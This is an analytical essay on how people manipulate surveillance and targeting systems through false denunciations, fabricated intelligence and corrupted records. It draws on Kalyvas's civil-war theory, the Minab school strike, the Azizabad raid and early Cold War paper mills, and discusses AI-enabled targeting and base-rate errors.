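# How Watched Populations Manipulate Surveillance and Targeting Systems, and What AI Changes

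## What surveillance and targeting systems take from the people they watch

Surveillance and targeting systems are the procedures states and armies use to pick out particular people, households or buildings for an action such as an arrest, an air strike, a tax demand or a food ration. A police card index is one such system, and so is software that ranks every phone user in a city by how likely they are to belong to a militia. Both rely on inputs, meaning anything a system takes in about people, such as a report, an entry in a register or a sensor reading. The people described usually care what the authority decides, and many of them can change what it learns about them and about each other.

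Several fields study this manipulation, mostly separately. Historians study denunciations, which are reports to an authority that accuse a named person. Economists and political scientists study how censuses are affected when money or seats in parliament depend on the headcount. Computer scientists study strategic classification, in which people subject to a decision rule change their behaviour to get a better result. An AI-enabled control system is a policing, military or administrative system that uses machine learning to sort, score or select people. The fields now overlap more because such a system can draw on all the older kinds of input at once.

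### From input to action

Surveillance and targeting systems turn information into action in a few steps that differ little from one system to another. The first is collection, which gathers the raw information. Identification ties that information to a particular person or place, and in selection an official or a program picks those that warrant action. The arrest or strike follows. The last step is feedback, when somebody should check what happened and correct the records but may not.

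Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account by a group that tracks civilian harm in war, follows a fictional man named Christo through such a chain. Software that scans satellite images flags a disused community centre because unmarked trucks come and go. The army starts tracking every phone that enters the area. One phone sends a text, which a translation program renders with the words "launching soon", and the duty translator is away. Telecoms records link the SIM card to Christo, aged 30. Another program then uses his calls, contacts, posts and appearances on hacked street cameras to score, from 1 to 10, how likely he is to belong to the enemy army. He scores seven, which is the threshold. An analyst with three minutes to review the evidence skips part of it and confirms the score. According to Airwars, advanced militaries already use the technology in the story, including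 in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

Other people could have influenced almost everything in Christo's file. A cousin could have registered the SIM card in his name or borrowed the phone. About 20% of his Instagram followers belong to the enemy army, but he has little control over who follows him. Known enemy personnel had "liked" the two posts that count against him.

Surveillance and targeting files combine reports from people, registers and sensor traces, which fail in different ways. A report takes little effort to make and can name anybody. A register is a list that an authority keeps, such as a census, a ration roll, a SIM database or a list of military targets. Clerks copy entries from one register to the next, so a false entry can remain after the person who made it has died. Sensor traces, such as phone locations, camera images and fingerprints, still have to be interpreted, even though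 they need no witness and so look harder to fake. If a phone is recorded near a military base, for example, somebody has to infer who carried it there and why.

### Four ways to corrupt an input

People can invent an input, flood the channel that carries it, withhold it, or change the behaviour it measures. Each of these works on all three kinds of input:

| | Reports by people | Registers | Sensor traces |
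|---|---|---|---|
| Invent | Accuse a rival of hiding weapons | Enrol children who do not exist | Park a dummy vehicle under a drone |
| Flood | Send a tip line thousands of worthless tips | File claims faster than clerks can check them | Set out more decoys than analysts can examine |
| Withhold | Keep quiet about a neighbour who fights | Avoid registration | Leave the phone at home |
| Change the behaviour | Praise the government in front of suspected informants | Split a household to get under an income limit | Carry supplies by motorcycle once trucks draw strikes |

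Each method also does different damage. Invention tends to produce false positives, where the system flags innocent people, while withholding produces false negatives, where it misses real targets. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer quoted in Air Force Times, said automatic targeting yields less than half of the targets because the rest are under camouflage. Flooding uses up checkers' time, so good reports wait alongside bad ones. A change of behaviour is harder to police than any of these, since every record may be accurate. The household really has split, and the supplies really do travel by motorcycle, but the authority can no longer infer what it wanted to know from the record.

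A private person gains most by inventing information. A single accusation can turn a state or a foreign army against a creditor or a rival for land. Afghans did this when they passed US forces false tips about personal enemies. Denunciations made for personal gain are malicious even when they are true, and authorities keep listening partly because some are true.

Communities can gain by manipulating a number that determines a benefit, such as the headcount used to allocate aid. They can also protect their members by keeping silent or by flooding a tip line that threatens their neighbours. These efforts need either many participants or one clerk who is willing to help.

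An armed group mostly wants to stay hidden, but it may also plant false targets so that its enemy wastes munitions, or kills civilians and loses public goodwill. It can also punish people who inform on it, so a village that stays silent may support the group or fear it, and the two look the same from outside.

### Legibility and Goodhart's law

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott gave an influential explanation of why authorities rely on inputs that are so easy to manipulate. A state cannot govern a society in its full local detail, so it simplifies the society until officials can count it, tax it and draft soldiers from it. Scott called the result legibility, and counted permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers among its tools. Officials can then make decisions about a village they have never visited, using only the few features that somebody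 chose to record.

In one of Scott's examples, France taxed houses from the 1790s by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street to estimate the size of the house. Peasants responded by building and rebuilding with as few openings as they could, and Scott held that the effects on their health lasted for more than a century.

Goodhart's law generalises the point. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The better-known wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The law doesn't specify how quickly this happens, which depends on whether people know or can guess the rule and how hard it is for them to change what is measured. Bricking up a window,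 for example, is much easier than changing fingerprints.

### Error without a manipulator: the school in Minab

Many false inputs occur without manipulation. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counted at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media gave higher figures.

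The school had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall was built between the two at some point from 2013 to 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The US military's preliminary inquiry found that US Central Command had taken the coordinates from an outdated database at the Defense Intelligence Agency, in which the school still belonged to the compound, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026).

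The military had several chances to catch the mistake. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cited public reporting that one analyst had raised concerns about the building as early as 2019, but that the military kept revalidating it as a target. Three sources told CNN that the platform officials used to develop targets displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence, which the officials bypassed for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed that account and one source's statement that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the site, but the findings never reached the database.

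Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error, not new technology, was probably to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same, and added that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. In October, however, Bloomberg reported, according to Crust News, that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. Both accounts may be right. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a program that combines data and supports targeting decisions, to identify top-priority targets in the campaign and help choose the weapons. The entry was outdated before the software processed it, but such software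 can take an outdated entry to a launch order faster than staff working by hand.

A UN fact-finding mission judged the conduct more harshly. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out both a stray missile and collateral damage from the attack on the compound, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That finding fits a wrong entry in a target list. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and held that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The US government rejected the findings. Calling Minab an honest error therefore identifies only the source of the false information and leaves the question of guilt open. None of these accounts describes anyone in Minab giving the United States false information, and the mission described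 the school as clearly identifiable, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

The case is not unusual. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares it to two US strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike on misidentified people killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

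Feedback on strikes also faltered. Analysts normally assess a notable strike in three stages, and in the third they review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Sources told CNN that nobody had ordered that stage for the Minab strike by early July (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). They also said that Central Command had locked down interview material that could have helped commanders avoid mistakes in the strikes they were still launching. A US official disputed the criticism and told CNN that the internal investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

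Error and manipulation call for different remedies. A fresh satellite image will expose an outdated database entry, because the entry doesn't adapt to being checked. A manipulator does adapt. If the army starts checking images, he stops parking dummy vehicles and starts sending tips. He also chooses whom the false information will harm or benefit. But both kinds of false entry persist when nobody rechecks the database, so a planted entry will last as long as the outdated one in Minab did.

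### Rare targets and the share of false flags

Even with no manipulator and no stale records, a system that screens a large population for a few targets will mostly flag the wrong people. The reason is the base rate, the share of real targets in the population being screened. Let b be the base rate, h the share of real targets that the system catches, and f the share of innocent people that it flags by mistake. Then:

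share of flagged people who are real targets = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

In a city of 1,000,000 people with 100 real targets, a system that catches 90% of the targets and flags 1% of the innocent would find 90 targets, miss 10, and flag 9,999 innocent people. Only about 0.9% of the 10,089 people flagged would be real targets, so an officer who arrested all of them would be wrong more than 99 times in 100. The system's makers could still truthfully call it 99% accurate, because it would classify about 99% of the city correctly.

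Even if the system found all 100 targets, the share of correct flags would rise only to about 1%. Lowering the false-positive rate would help far more. For half of the flags to be correct, the system could flag no more than about one in 11,000 innocent people. A second check also helps a great deal if it is independent of the first.

Values of h and f from a test may not hold in the field, either. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 showed that Maven recognised objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old and concern objects rather than suspects, but they show how much accuracy can change with conditions.

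People can also change the rates. Suppose that half of the 90 targets the system would have caught change their habits and evade it. The flagged group then holds 45 real targets among 10,044 people, or 0.45%. Suppose instead that the targets don't change their habits, but false reports double the rate of mistaken flags to 2%. The group then holds 90 real targets among 20,088 people, also 0.45%. An authority that tracked only the share of correct flags could not tell the first case, in which 45 more targets escape, from the second, in which 9,999 more innocent people come under suspicion. It could detect the second case by also tracking the total number of people flagged.

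The arithmetic also explains why authorities value reports from people who know the area. Suppose that good local information narrows the search from the whole city to 1,000 people, including all 100 targets. The same system now flags 90 targets and only nine innocent people, so about 91% of its flags are right. The improvement comes entirely from the base rate, which has risen from one in 10,000 to one in ten. An officer who trusts a tip treats the person named as one of the 1,000, so a false tip can put any of the city's million people in that group.

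## False tips against personal enemies

An officer who relies on an informant's local knowledge can end up acting on the informant's quarrels too. Researchers have repeatedly found such quarrels behind killings that looked political. In 1942, during the Japanese occupation of the Philippines, assassins killed eight prominent men in Iloilo. The historian Alfred McCoy traced all eight deaths to pre-war contests between local factions for mayoral and council posts. *The Ontology of "Political Violence"* (Kalyvas, 2003) includes McCoy's finding among dozens of similar ones from other civil wars. In Guatemala, for instance, the army told a militia leader in the hamlet of Emol Central to make an example of local "subversives", and he chose his victims from Kotoh, the hamlet's traditional rival.

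Kalyvas concluded that armed groups and civilians produce such violence jointly. The group attacks people whom locals name, and each side gets something it could not easily have got alone. He developed this idea into a theory of where accusations do and don't lead to killings, in "A Theory of Irregular War I" and later chapters of *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006).

### Why armed groups depend on denunciations

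The theory applies to irregular wars, in which there are no front lines and at least one side's fighters hide among civilians. The CIA estimated that less than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam from 1966 to 1968 led to any contact with the insurgents.

An army that cannot find its enemies may punish whole villages instead. This worked for the Germans in northern Greece in October 1941, when the partisans were very weak. The Germans burned two villages and shot all 207 male inhabitants. Men from the surrounding villages formed militias to keep the partisans out, and some handed partisans over. By 1943 the partisans could protect civilians, and similar reprisals no longer had that effect. Kalyvas argued that indiscriminate violence usually backfires against a serious opponent, because people who risk death whatever they do will turn to whoever can protect them. Armed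 groups therefore tend to move towards selective violence, which targets individuals for what they have supposedly done.

An armed group needs names to use violence selectively. It can get some of them from captured documents, torture, or informants, who supply information repeatedly and often for pay. Kalyvas thought willing civilians were the most common source and probably the most effective. Most of these civilians come forward once to denounce somebody they know, while regular informants are expensive and hard to recruit in contested countryside.

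Some people inform out of loyalty to a cause and others for private ends, sometimes with accurate information. During the Second World War, the Germans burned the Norwegian village of Telavaag and deported its men after learning, correctly, that British agents passed through it. The information came from a woman who had not received her share of the coffee and other goods the agents brought in.

### The informer's calculation

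Kalyvas's model concentrates on what keeps people from denouncing others, mainly the fear of reprisal, and makes no assumption about why they denounce. In a small community, a dead victim's relatives can often guess who named him. Few would kill the denouncer themselves, but in a civil war they can report him to the other side. Kalyvas called this counterdenunciation.

In the model, Anna and Boris (the names are added here) live in the same village, and each has ties to a different armed group. Let x be what Anna would gain from Boris's death and y what she would lose by her own, with y larger than x. Let p be the probability that her group kills Boris once she has named him, and q the probability that his family then gets her killed through the other group. If Boris stays silent, the expected value to Anna of denouncing him is:

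p × (x − q × y)

The result is positive only if q is smaller than x/y. In a simulation, Kalyvas set x at 33 and y at 100, so Anna would denounce Boris if the risk of reprisal were below 33%. At a risk of 10%, the bracket is 33 − 10 = 23, so she denounces him. At 50%, it is 33 − 50 = −17, so she keeps quiet. Changing p affects the size of her expected gain or loss but not which choice is better, because in the model Boris's family retaliates only if he dies.

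Control of the village determines q. If Anna's group dominates, Boris's relatives will struggle to reach anybody who can avenge him, and her group can protect her. If the two groups are equally strong, both villagers face a high risk and neither talks. Kalyvas compared this stalemate to mutually assured destruction between nuclear powers. One Greek villager told Kalyvas that he had not denounced the leftists who caused his uncle's death because partisans were still roaming around the village.

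### The five zones of control

A denunciation kills nobody unless an armed group acts on it. Kalyvas therefore combined the informer's calculation with the group's own, and worked out what should happen in five zones:

| Zone | Who controls it | Is it safe to denounce? | Does the dominant group act? | Predicted selective killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government, fully | Yes, to the government | Seldom | Little |
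| 2 | Government, mostly | Fairly safe, to the government | Yes | High, by the government |
| 3 | Both sides equally | No | Neither side gets the names it wants | Little |
| 4 | Insurgents, mostly | Fairly safe, to the insurgents | Yes | High, by the insurgents |
| 5 | Insurgents, fully | Yes, to the insurgents | Seldom | Little |

Kalyvas predicted that zone 3, where the two sides compete most evenly, would be comparatively peaceful for civilians, although one might expect the most killing there. Many residents there help both sides, but they don't inform on each other.

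Zones 1 and 5 need a different explanation, because people under full control can denounce their neighbours most safely, and the informer's calculation alone would predict plenty of accusations there. Kalyvas argued that the group in charge would disbelieve most of them, because its rival is absent, so hardly anybody can be helping that rival, and because the group can watch the population directly. People stop making accusations after a few lead nowhere. Denunciations that end in a death should therefore be most common where control is strong but incomplete, because the denouncer has enough protection to speak and the group has enough hidden enemies to take the accusation seriously.

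Accusations lose credibility under full control because of a base-rate effect. Suppose private quarrels produce 20 false accusations a year in a district, whoever controls it. If the rival has 40 helpers there and neighbours report 30 of them, 30 of the 50 accusations are true, or 60%. If the rival has one helper left and somebody reports him, only one accusation in 21 is true, or about 5%, so a commander has far less reason to believe any given accusation.

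### The test in the Argolid

Kalyvas tested the theory on the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the German occupation. He reconstructed events village by village from interviews, court archives and secondary sources. According to Balcells's (2016) review of his book, *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, the data cover 62 localities in each of four periods between September 1943 and October 1944, or 248 observations. Farms in the region were of similar size, so differences in landholding could not easily explain why some villages saw more killing than others.

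The regressions matched the main prediction, with violence by the occupiers and their Greek allies higher in zone 2 and violence by the insurgents higher in zone 4. Kalyvas also identified people who had denounced the victims, and often found that denouncer and victim had earlier quarrelled over an inheritance, a love affair or a business deal. Such quarrels may explain who denounced whom, but the number of pre-war lawsuits in a village, a proxy for quarrels, did not significantly predict how much violence it suffered.

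Kalyvas (2012), in *Empirics II*, described the results as "broadly supportive" and examined where the theory failed. In some villages it predicted killings that did not happen. He suggested that people who had once avoided bloodshed under pressure later felt bound to return the favour, even when denouncing somebody would have benefited them. Elsewhere, killings occurred that the theory had not predicted. He attributed some of them to revenge, which people mostly took when they had little reason to fear retaliation.

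The town of Ermioni shows how such restraint could come about. In June 1944, the Germans arrested several men there whom others had accused of belonging to the insurgent organisation that had been running the town. An assembly of 80 residents voted by secret ballot on whether to hand over 15 local people, and chose to give up more than half. The result surprised everyone, and a smaller committee then sought advice in Kranidi, the local capital, where the Germans had just shot six men whom the townspeople had handed over in a similar way. Ermioni freed all its prisoners. Kalyvas recounts that when the insurgents returned, the former prisoners interceded to prevent reprisals.

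Balcells considered the theory well supported but objected to several parts of it. If a village counts as fully controlled only once no opponents remain, the definition partly guarantees that few people will die there. A researcher who knew a region less well might also classify its villages differently. And in the Spanish Civil War, Franco's forces killed many people in areas they already fully controlled, where they still wanted to identify their opponents and more than enough people volunteered to inform on them.

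### Armies with other sources

Later studies showed that the theory works best where an armed group has few sources of information besides neighbours. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2012) reviewed several of these studies. US military data on Vietnamese hamlets matched the theory's predictions. The Vietcong killed selectively much more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than in those they fully controlled or those that both sides contested.

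The Colombian city of Barrancabermeja fitted less well. Gonzalo Vargas found that right-wing paramilitaries could pick out individuals even in neighbourhoods that guerrillas nearly controlled. Most of their information came from guerrillas who had changed sides, so the paramilitaries didn't have to wait until civilians felt safe enough to inform. They also killed to protect rackets and impose codes of conduct, which had little to do with stopping people from helping the enemy.

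In the West Bank and Gaza, Ravi Bhavnani, Dan Miodownik and Hyun Jin Choi found that Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled. They attributed this to the quality of Israel's information and its far greater power. In Vietnam, Rex Douglass found that the South Vietnamese government obtained information even in contested and rebel-held areas. Communities that supplied more information suffered more selective violence but less indiscriminate violence. His explanation was that a credible threat of random attack can push civilians to talk despite the risk of reprisal.

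Kalyvas accepted that his original model relied too heavily on civilian denunciations as the source of information. Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025) proposed extending the model in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model* by combining it with James Fearon's work on war as a failure of bargaining, so that one model could cover both battles and attacks on civilians.

### Denunciation under full control: the Gestapo files

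Nazi Germany, like Franco's Spain, acted on denunciations in territory it fully controlled. It is the best-studied case, partly because researchers can read surviving files of the Gestapo, the secret police. Denouncers rarely admit what they did. In his fieldwork in Greece, Kalyvas met people who admitted taking part in violence but nobody who openly admitted denouncing someone.

Gellately (1997) recounts in *Denunciations and Nazi Germany* that several historians since about 1990 have argued that ordinary citizens who volunteered information played a crucial part in everyday terror. His own work used a sample of Düsseldorf Gestapo files that the sociologist Reinhard Mann had compiled. Reports from the public had started a substantial minority of those cases, and private motives appeared more often than political ones, though the files often revealed no motive. Denouncers also had good reason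 to present a grudge as loyalty, so a count based on police files may overstate political motives.

The Gestapo noticed that people were using denunciations against personal enemies. In 1941, its Berlin headquarters warned local offices about denunciations between relatives, especially husbands and wives. Anyone who denounced a spouse now had to state under oath whether divorce proceedings had begun or were planned. The minister of justice added that a denunciation would not automatically win the accuser a divorce case, even if it uncovered a serious crime.

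The Gestapo kept acting on such reports, although Kalyvas's theory implies that a group in full control should distrust them. One reason may be that Nazi law made so many people guilty of something. In Kalyvas's model, the only offence is helping a rival army, which becomes rare once that army has gone. The Nazi state also punished jokes about its leaders, listening to foreign radio and relationships between Jews and non-Jews, so someone with a grudge had a fair chance of finding a real offence to report. Kalyvas also allowed for imprisonment and other non-lethal punishments under full control, and held that state terror follows a different logic from violence in civil war.

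Some historians think this research overstates the importance of denunciation. Eric Johnson argued in *Nazi Terror* (1999) that the Gestapo pursued Jews, Communists and its other chosen enemies largely on its own initiative, and that most Germans never denounced anybody. Counting files cannot settle the disagreement, because a neighbour's report of a joke and the destruction of a Communist cell may each count as one case. Gellately argued that the findings required historians to rethink what they meant by willingness, consent and support. A wife who reported her husband to get rid of him made the terror more effective, whatever she thought of Hitler.

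### Why false accusations go uncorrected

Armed groups generally know that many accusations are false. In Iraq, one American said that of a hundred tips from Iraqi intelligence, one had worked out. Captain Todd Brown said his soldiers there sometimes called a mission based on a personal vendetta the "Jerry Springer Show", after an American talk show famous for family rows. Yet Kalyvas found few cases in civil wars where armed groups checked accusations effectively, especially outside areas they fully controlled, although some groups punished false accusers. In 2003, the Colombian authorities arrested 74 people in the small town of Cartagena del Chairá on the word of one man, whom many residents accused of malice.

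Many groups look for outward signs that seem to support an accusation. Greek insurgents killed a village mayor. It seems that a man had denounced him because the mayor had falsely promised to marry the man's sister. The mayor also met the occupation authorities often, and Kalyvas thought this might have been the deciding factor. But such meetings were part of any mayor's job, so they were weak corroboration that he was a traitor.

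A campaign against informers can work even when it kills mostly the wrong people. The historian Peter Hart compared the victims of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) from 1916 to 1923 with British intelligence records. He found that very few had been informers, and that the IRA never suspected or punished the great majority of the real ones. British intelligence nevertheless judged the campaign highly effective.

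Kalyvas argues that selective violence deters people if they believe the killers chose their victims for a reason. People usually help the enemy in secret, so neighbours cannot tell whether a dead man was guilty, and many assume he was. An Algerian recalled how people reasoned about whether those killed by the FLN, the independence movement, were guilty: "they must have been, since the FLN executed them". An innocent victim's family knows the truth but may be too frightened to speak. A commander can therefore kill innocent people for years without hearing that his sources are unreliable.

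This only works if the mistakes are hard to see. A group with agents in the village can avoid the most obvious ones. A foreign army that bombs a house because of a tip often lacks such agents, and it may kill people who everyone in the area knows are innocent.

### Azizabad, August 2008

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Role and Oversight of Private Security Contractors in Afghanistan* (2010) contains an unusually detailed account of a raid that many Afghans blamed on a false tip. In 2007, the US Air Force was paying for construction at Shindand Airbase in western Afghanistan, and the security company ArmorGroup had a contract to guard the base. ArmorGroup hired most of its guards through two local strongmen, whom it called Mr. White and Mr. Pink. The leader of a US military team at the neighbouring base, who wanted to stop job-seekers from bothering his troops, had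 recommended Pink as a contact.

The two strongmen became rivals. In July 2007, an unidentified attacker shot and wounded White just outside the airbase. On 12 December, Pink shot him dead in the local bazaar. The construction company's security manager compared it to a mafia killing, after which the survivor gets "a bigger piece of the pie". Pink then reportedly joined a group of Taliban fighters in a nearby village. ArmorGroup turned to White's brother, whom it called Mr. White II, for guards. In the summer of 2008, a sister company that was clearing mines for the United Nations also hired White II, apparently for $12,350 a month, including his men's wages.

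Each camp now had a reason to turn the Americans against the other. After an attack on a van in March 2008, White II told ArmorGroup's acting site leader that Pink had staged it. US troops in the area proposed Pink as a military target, but the NATO-led command rejected the proposal for lack of reporting from human sources. White II faced accusations too. An Army sergeant heard that he was giving his contract money to Taliban commanders, but said "we really couldn't do anything" with information from a single source.

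The tip that led to the raid came from two Afghans whom the sergeant called Romeo and Juliet. They had already told him that White II planned to buy a government post for Mullah Sadeq, a Taliban commander whom US forces blamed for roadside bombs. On 21 August, they reported that Sadeq and other Taliban would meet that night at White II's home in the village of Azizabad.

A Marine officer passed this on to another US officer, who replied that White II was Sadeq's uncle and that Sadeq was pressing his uncle for some kind of deal, perhaps through the government's reconciliation scheme for insurgents. The reply corroborated a connection between the two men, but not a gathering of fighters that night. It also left open whether Sadeq wanted to fight on or change sides. That night, Romeo and Juliet called to say that Sadeq had arrived, and US and Afghan forces went in.

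They came under fire as they approached, and during the long battle they called in an AC-130 gunship and a drone that dropped a precision bomb. White II died, as did seven of his men who worked as guards for ArmorGroup or its sister company. A US military investigation put the dead at about 55 and classed 22 of them as anti-coalition militia, which leaves about 33 civilians. The investigators accepted that some of the 22 might have been security contractors. The UN mission in Afghanistan put civilian deaths far higher.

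Four days after the raid, a manager at the mine-clearance company wrote that the forces' local source was believed to belong to Pink's militia, and had pointed out White II's compound when asked where Sadeq was hiding. A spokesman for President Hamid Karzai said that someone had given the foreign forces false information out of personal animosity. Pink was under arrest in September, and in February 2009 an Afghan court sentenced him to death for providing the information that led to the raid. A later ruling overturned the verdict. The US investigation, led by Brigadier General Michael Callan, had already rejected the feud explanation as "disingenuous, without merit, and concretely disputed" by its evidence.

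The feud is well established, and so is the local tip that led to the raid. The evidence of a Taliban presence is substantial but mixed. Searchers found machine guns, thousands of rounds of ammunition, body armour and thousands of dollars in cash, all of which a man who supplied armed guards might own. His men might also have shot at strangers in the dark because they feared an attack by Pink. The searchers also found anti-tank mines and fuses, which are harder to explain this way. Pink's link to Romeo and Juliet rests on what contractors and Afghan officials believed and on a conviction that did not stand.

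The two explanations can both be true. One of Pink's allies could have reported a real Taliban meeting because he wanted White II dead, just as the woman in Telavaag reported real British agents. The informants' motives therefore have to be established separately from whether Sadeq or other Taliban were in the house. If the aim was to take over the contracts, the raid failed, because the mine-clearance company kept White II's men and hired another brother, Mr. White III, to lead them.

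### When a partner force chooses the target

Unlike a private accuser, who has to persuade an army to believe him, a partner force (a local army or militia that works with a foreign one) already has the foreign army's attention and may be able to ask for air support. It can also fabricate evidence. Kalyvas notes that the army's local agents in one Guatemalan town staged fake battles and wrote guerrilla graffiti to convince the army that rebels had infiltrated the town. Their aim was to keep running a protection racket.

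Somali officials made a similar accusation after a US air strike near the city of Galkayo in late September 2016. Puntland and Galmudug, two semi-autonomous regions, had clashed several times. Jessica Purkiss (2016) reported for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that Somali officials put the dead at 22 local soldiers and civilians. Galmudug officials said that the strike had hit their own forces and accused Puntland officials of requesting it on the pretext that the men belonged to al-Shabaab, the Islamist group that the United States was fighting in Somalia.

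US Africa Command said instead that al-Shabaab fighters had attacked Somali forces who were breaking up a bomb-making network, and that the United States had intervened to protect the Somali forces. Al-Shabaab told a BBC journalist that it had lost nobody and had no fighters or bases in the area. Armed groups have reasons to deny losses, but this denial supported Galmudug's account. The Pentagon first dismissed the reports of civilian deaths, then announced an inquiry a day later. US forces eventually conceded that the dead were local militiamen and not al-Shabaab.

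That concession establishes who died, but not why they were misidentified. Puntland's officials may have lied about a rival, or their troops may have come under fire and misjudged who was shooting. Galmudug also had an interest in blaming Puntland, and the accusation of deliberate deception remains unproven.

How an army can guard against a false tip depends on whether the tip comes from a private grudge or a partner's rivalry. A grudge usually concerns one person or family, and neighbours often know about it, so an officer may discover it by questioning several of them separately. A partner force, however, may supply the interpreter, the guide and the confirming report as well as the original tip. Its reports then amount to a single source, and an army that openly doubts them risks losing the partner's cooperation. But a rivalry between two regional governments is seldom secret. Before a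 strike near Galkayo, the US military could have asked Galmudug where its forces were, but asking might have warned the target if Puntland was telling the truth.

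## Paid informants who invent intelligence

Unlike a person with a grudge, who needs a real enemy to denounce, an informant who sells reports can make up the names, the meetings and the weapons. Intelligence officers call this fabrication, and they are most exposed to it when they pay for news from places they cannot visit. Some fabricators have wanted a visa instead of cash, and others have wanted a foreign army to overthrow the government at home.

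### When inventing pays

A simple condition illustrates the fabricator's choice. Let w be the pay for a report, d the probability that the buyer detects an invented one, and P the penalty for getting caught. If a fabricator who gets caught also loses the pay, inventing a report is worthwhile when:

(1 − d) × w > d × P

If an informant receives a payment of w = 100 for each invented report that goes undetected and a penalty of P = 400 for each one that is detected, the buyer must detect more than 20% of inventions to deter them. At exactly 20%, the informant's expected gain and expected loss are both 80. With no penalty, inventing reports is profitable on average unless the buyer detects every one.

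Paying more can make the problem worse. Suppose a real agent in a police state wants 300 for risking his life. At 100, he stays away, and the only people offering reports are those who invent them and so run no risk. At 300, the buyer may get the real agent, but must now detect more than 43% of invented reports to deter fabricators.

Few fabricators go to prison, so the main penalty for a regular informant is the loss of future pay. That penalty is smaller if he can sell to several intelligence services that don't share information about their informants.

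### The paper mills of the early Cold War

After the Second World War, the United States badly needed information about the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe but had few agents there. Refugees from those countries offered to help. One was Bohumil Svoboda, a mining engineer who fled Czechoslovakia in 1948. In August 1950 he supplied the text of a supposed treaty giving the Soviet Union rights to Czechoslovak uranium, then 76 more reports in two months. He claimed to have sources in Soviet ministries and several armies, and eventually reported that China planned to invade Formosa (Taiwan). By September 1952 he had admitted making it all up, using names of people he knew or had read about in the newspaper. He had wanted the money to get out of a crowded refugee camp.

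The CIA called larger operations of this kind "paper mills." The historian Mark Stout describes them in a chapter of Johnson's *Intelligence*, drawing on the agency's own studies. Paper mills sold a mixture of real information, published news, propaganda and invented claims, often to raise money for an émigré political cause. The mixture made their reports hard to evaluate, because an analyst who checked one detail might find it was true.

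An article in the CIA's classified journal in the late 1950s estimated that fabricators and paper mills had produced more than half of the material received on several of the most important countries. Richard Helms, who later led the agency, recalled that dealing with fabricators took up a third of its operational effort in Austria as late as 1951. A CIA study of February 1952 examined 18 cases: six paper mills, six individual fabricators, five hybrids and one apparent Soviet provocation. These figures are rough, and the estimate of more than half refers to the volume of material, not to how much of it analysts believed. The CIA also wanted rival agencies to disclose their sources, which gave it a reason to publicise the problem within the government.

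The Association of Hungarian Veterans had some real agents but became a paper mill. General András Zákó, Hungary's last wartime head of military intelligence, led it with his assistant, Miklos Korponay. In 1947 they offered their services to the US Army's Counterintelligence Corps without mentioning that they already supplied the British and the French. American and British officers learned from each other that they were buying the same material. Korponay protested that his goal was to defeat communism, so it shouldn't matter which free countries he sold to.

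By October 1947, Korponay had also admitted losing contact with his organisation's members in Hungary, though he was sure money would restore it. The group had couriers and agents after that, but the Hungarian secret police caught or recruited many of them. In January 1950, Hungarian agents murdered Attila Kovacs, who seems to have run the group's spy network from memory. The CIA believed the resistance groups inside Hungary were virtually extinct by then. The veterans kept selling reports, and the CIA received some a second time through allied services.

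Besides money, the leaders wanted to return to power. They could do so only if the West won a war, so they had reason to describe Hungary as both threatening and ready to revolt. Their newspaper predicted that most Hungarian soldiers would desert to the West if war came.

In 1951, a CIA officer named Walter Jessel concluded that much of the group's intelligence was fabricated. When he briefed the heads of the other intelligence agencies that August, the Air Force's intelligence chief asked, "Who in the Air Force could be buying this crap?" Jessel replied that the Air Force was far from the only customer. US agencies stopped buying the group's intelligence, although the CIA's covert-action branch kept its own ties to Zákó. *Early Cold War intelligence paper mills* (2024) adds that US intelligence took over the group's good sources.

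The CIA's 1952 study recommended limits on payments and an end to anonymous sources. CIA officers bought a few reports on trial and then investigated the middleman, using name checks, telephone taps and surveillance. Helms complained that this took an "unconscionable" amount of time. But the checks raised the chance of detecting fabrication and exposed suppliers who had no agents.

The US government also planned a central register to stop fabricators dismissed by one agency from moving to another. The Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Interagency Source Registry* (1957) sets out the procedures. An agency would submit a source's date and place of birth, and if another agency had already listed someone with the same details, the register would alert both. If a known fabricator seemed likely to keep selling, the register would send a "burn" notice denouncing him to US agencies and, where necessary,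 to friendly foreign services. In the condition above, this would raise both d and P.

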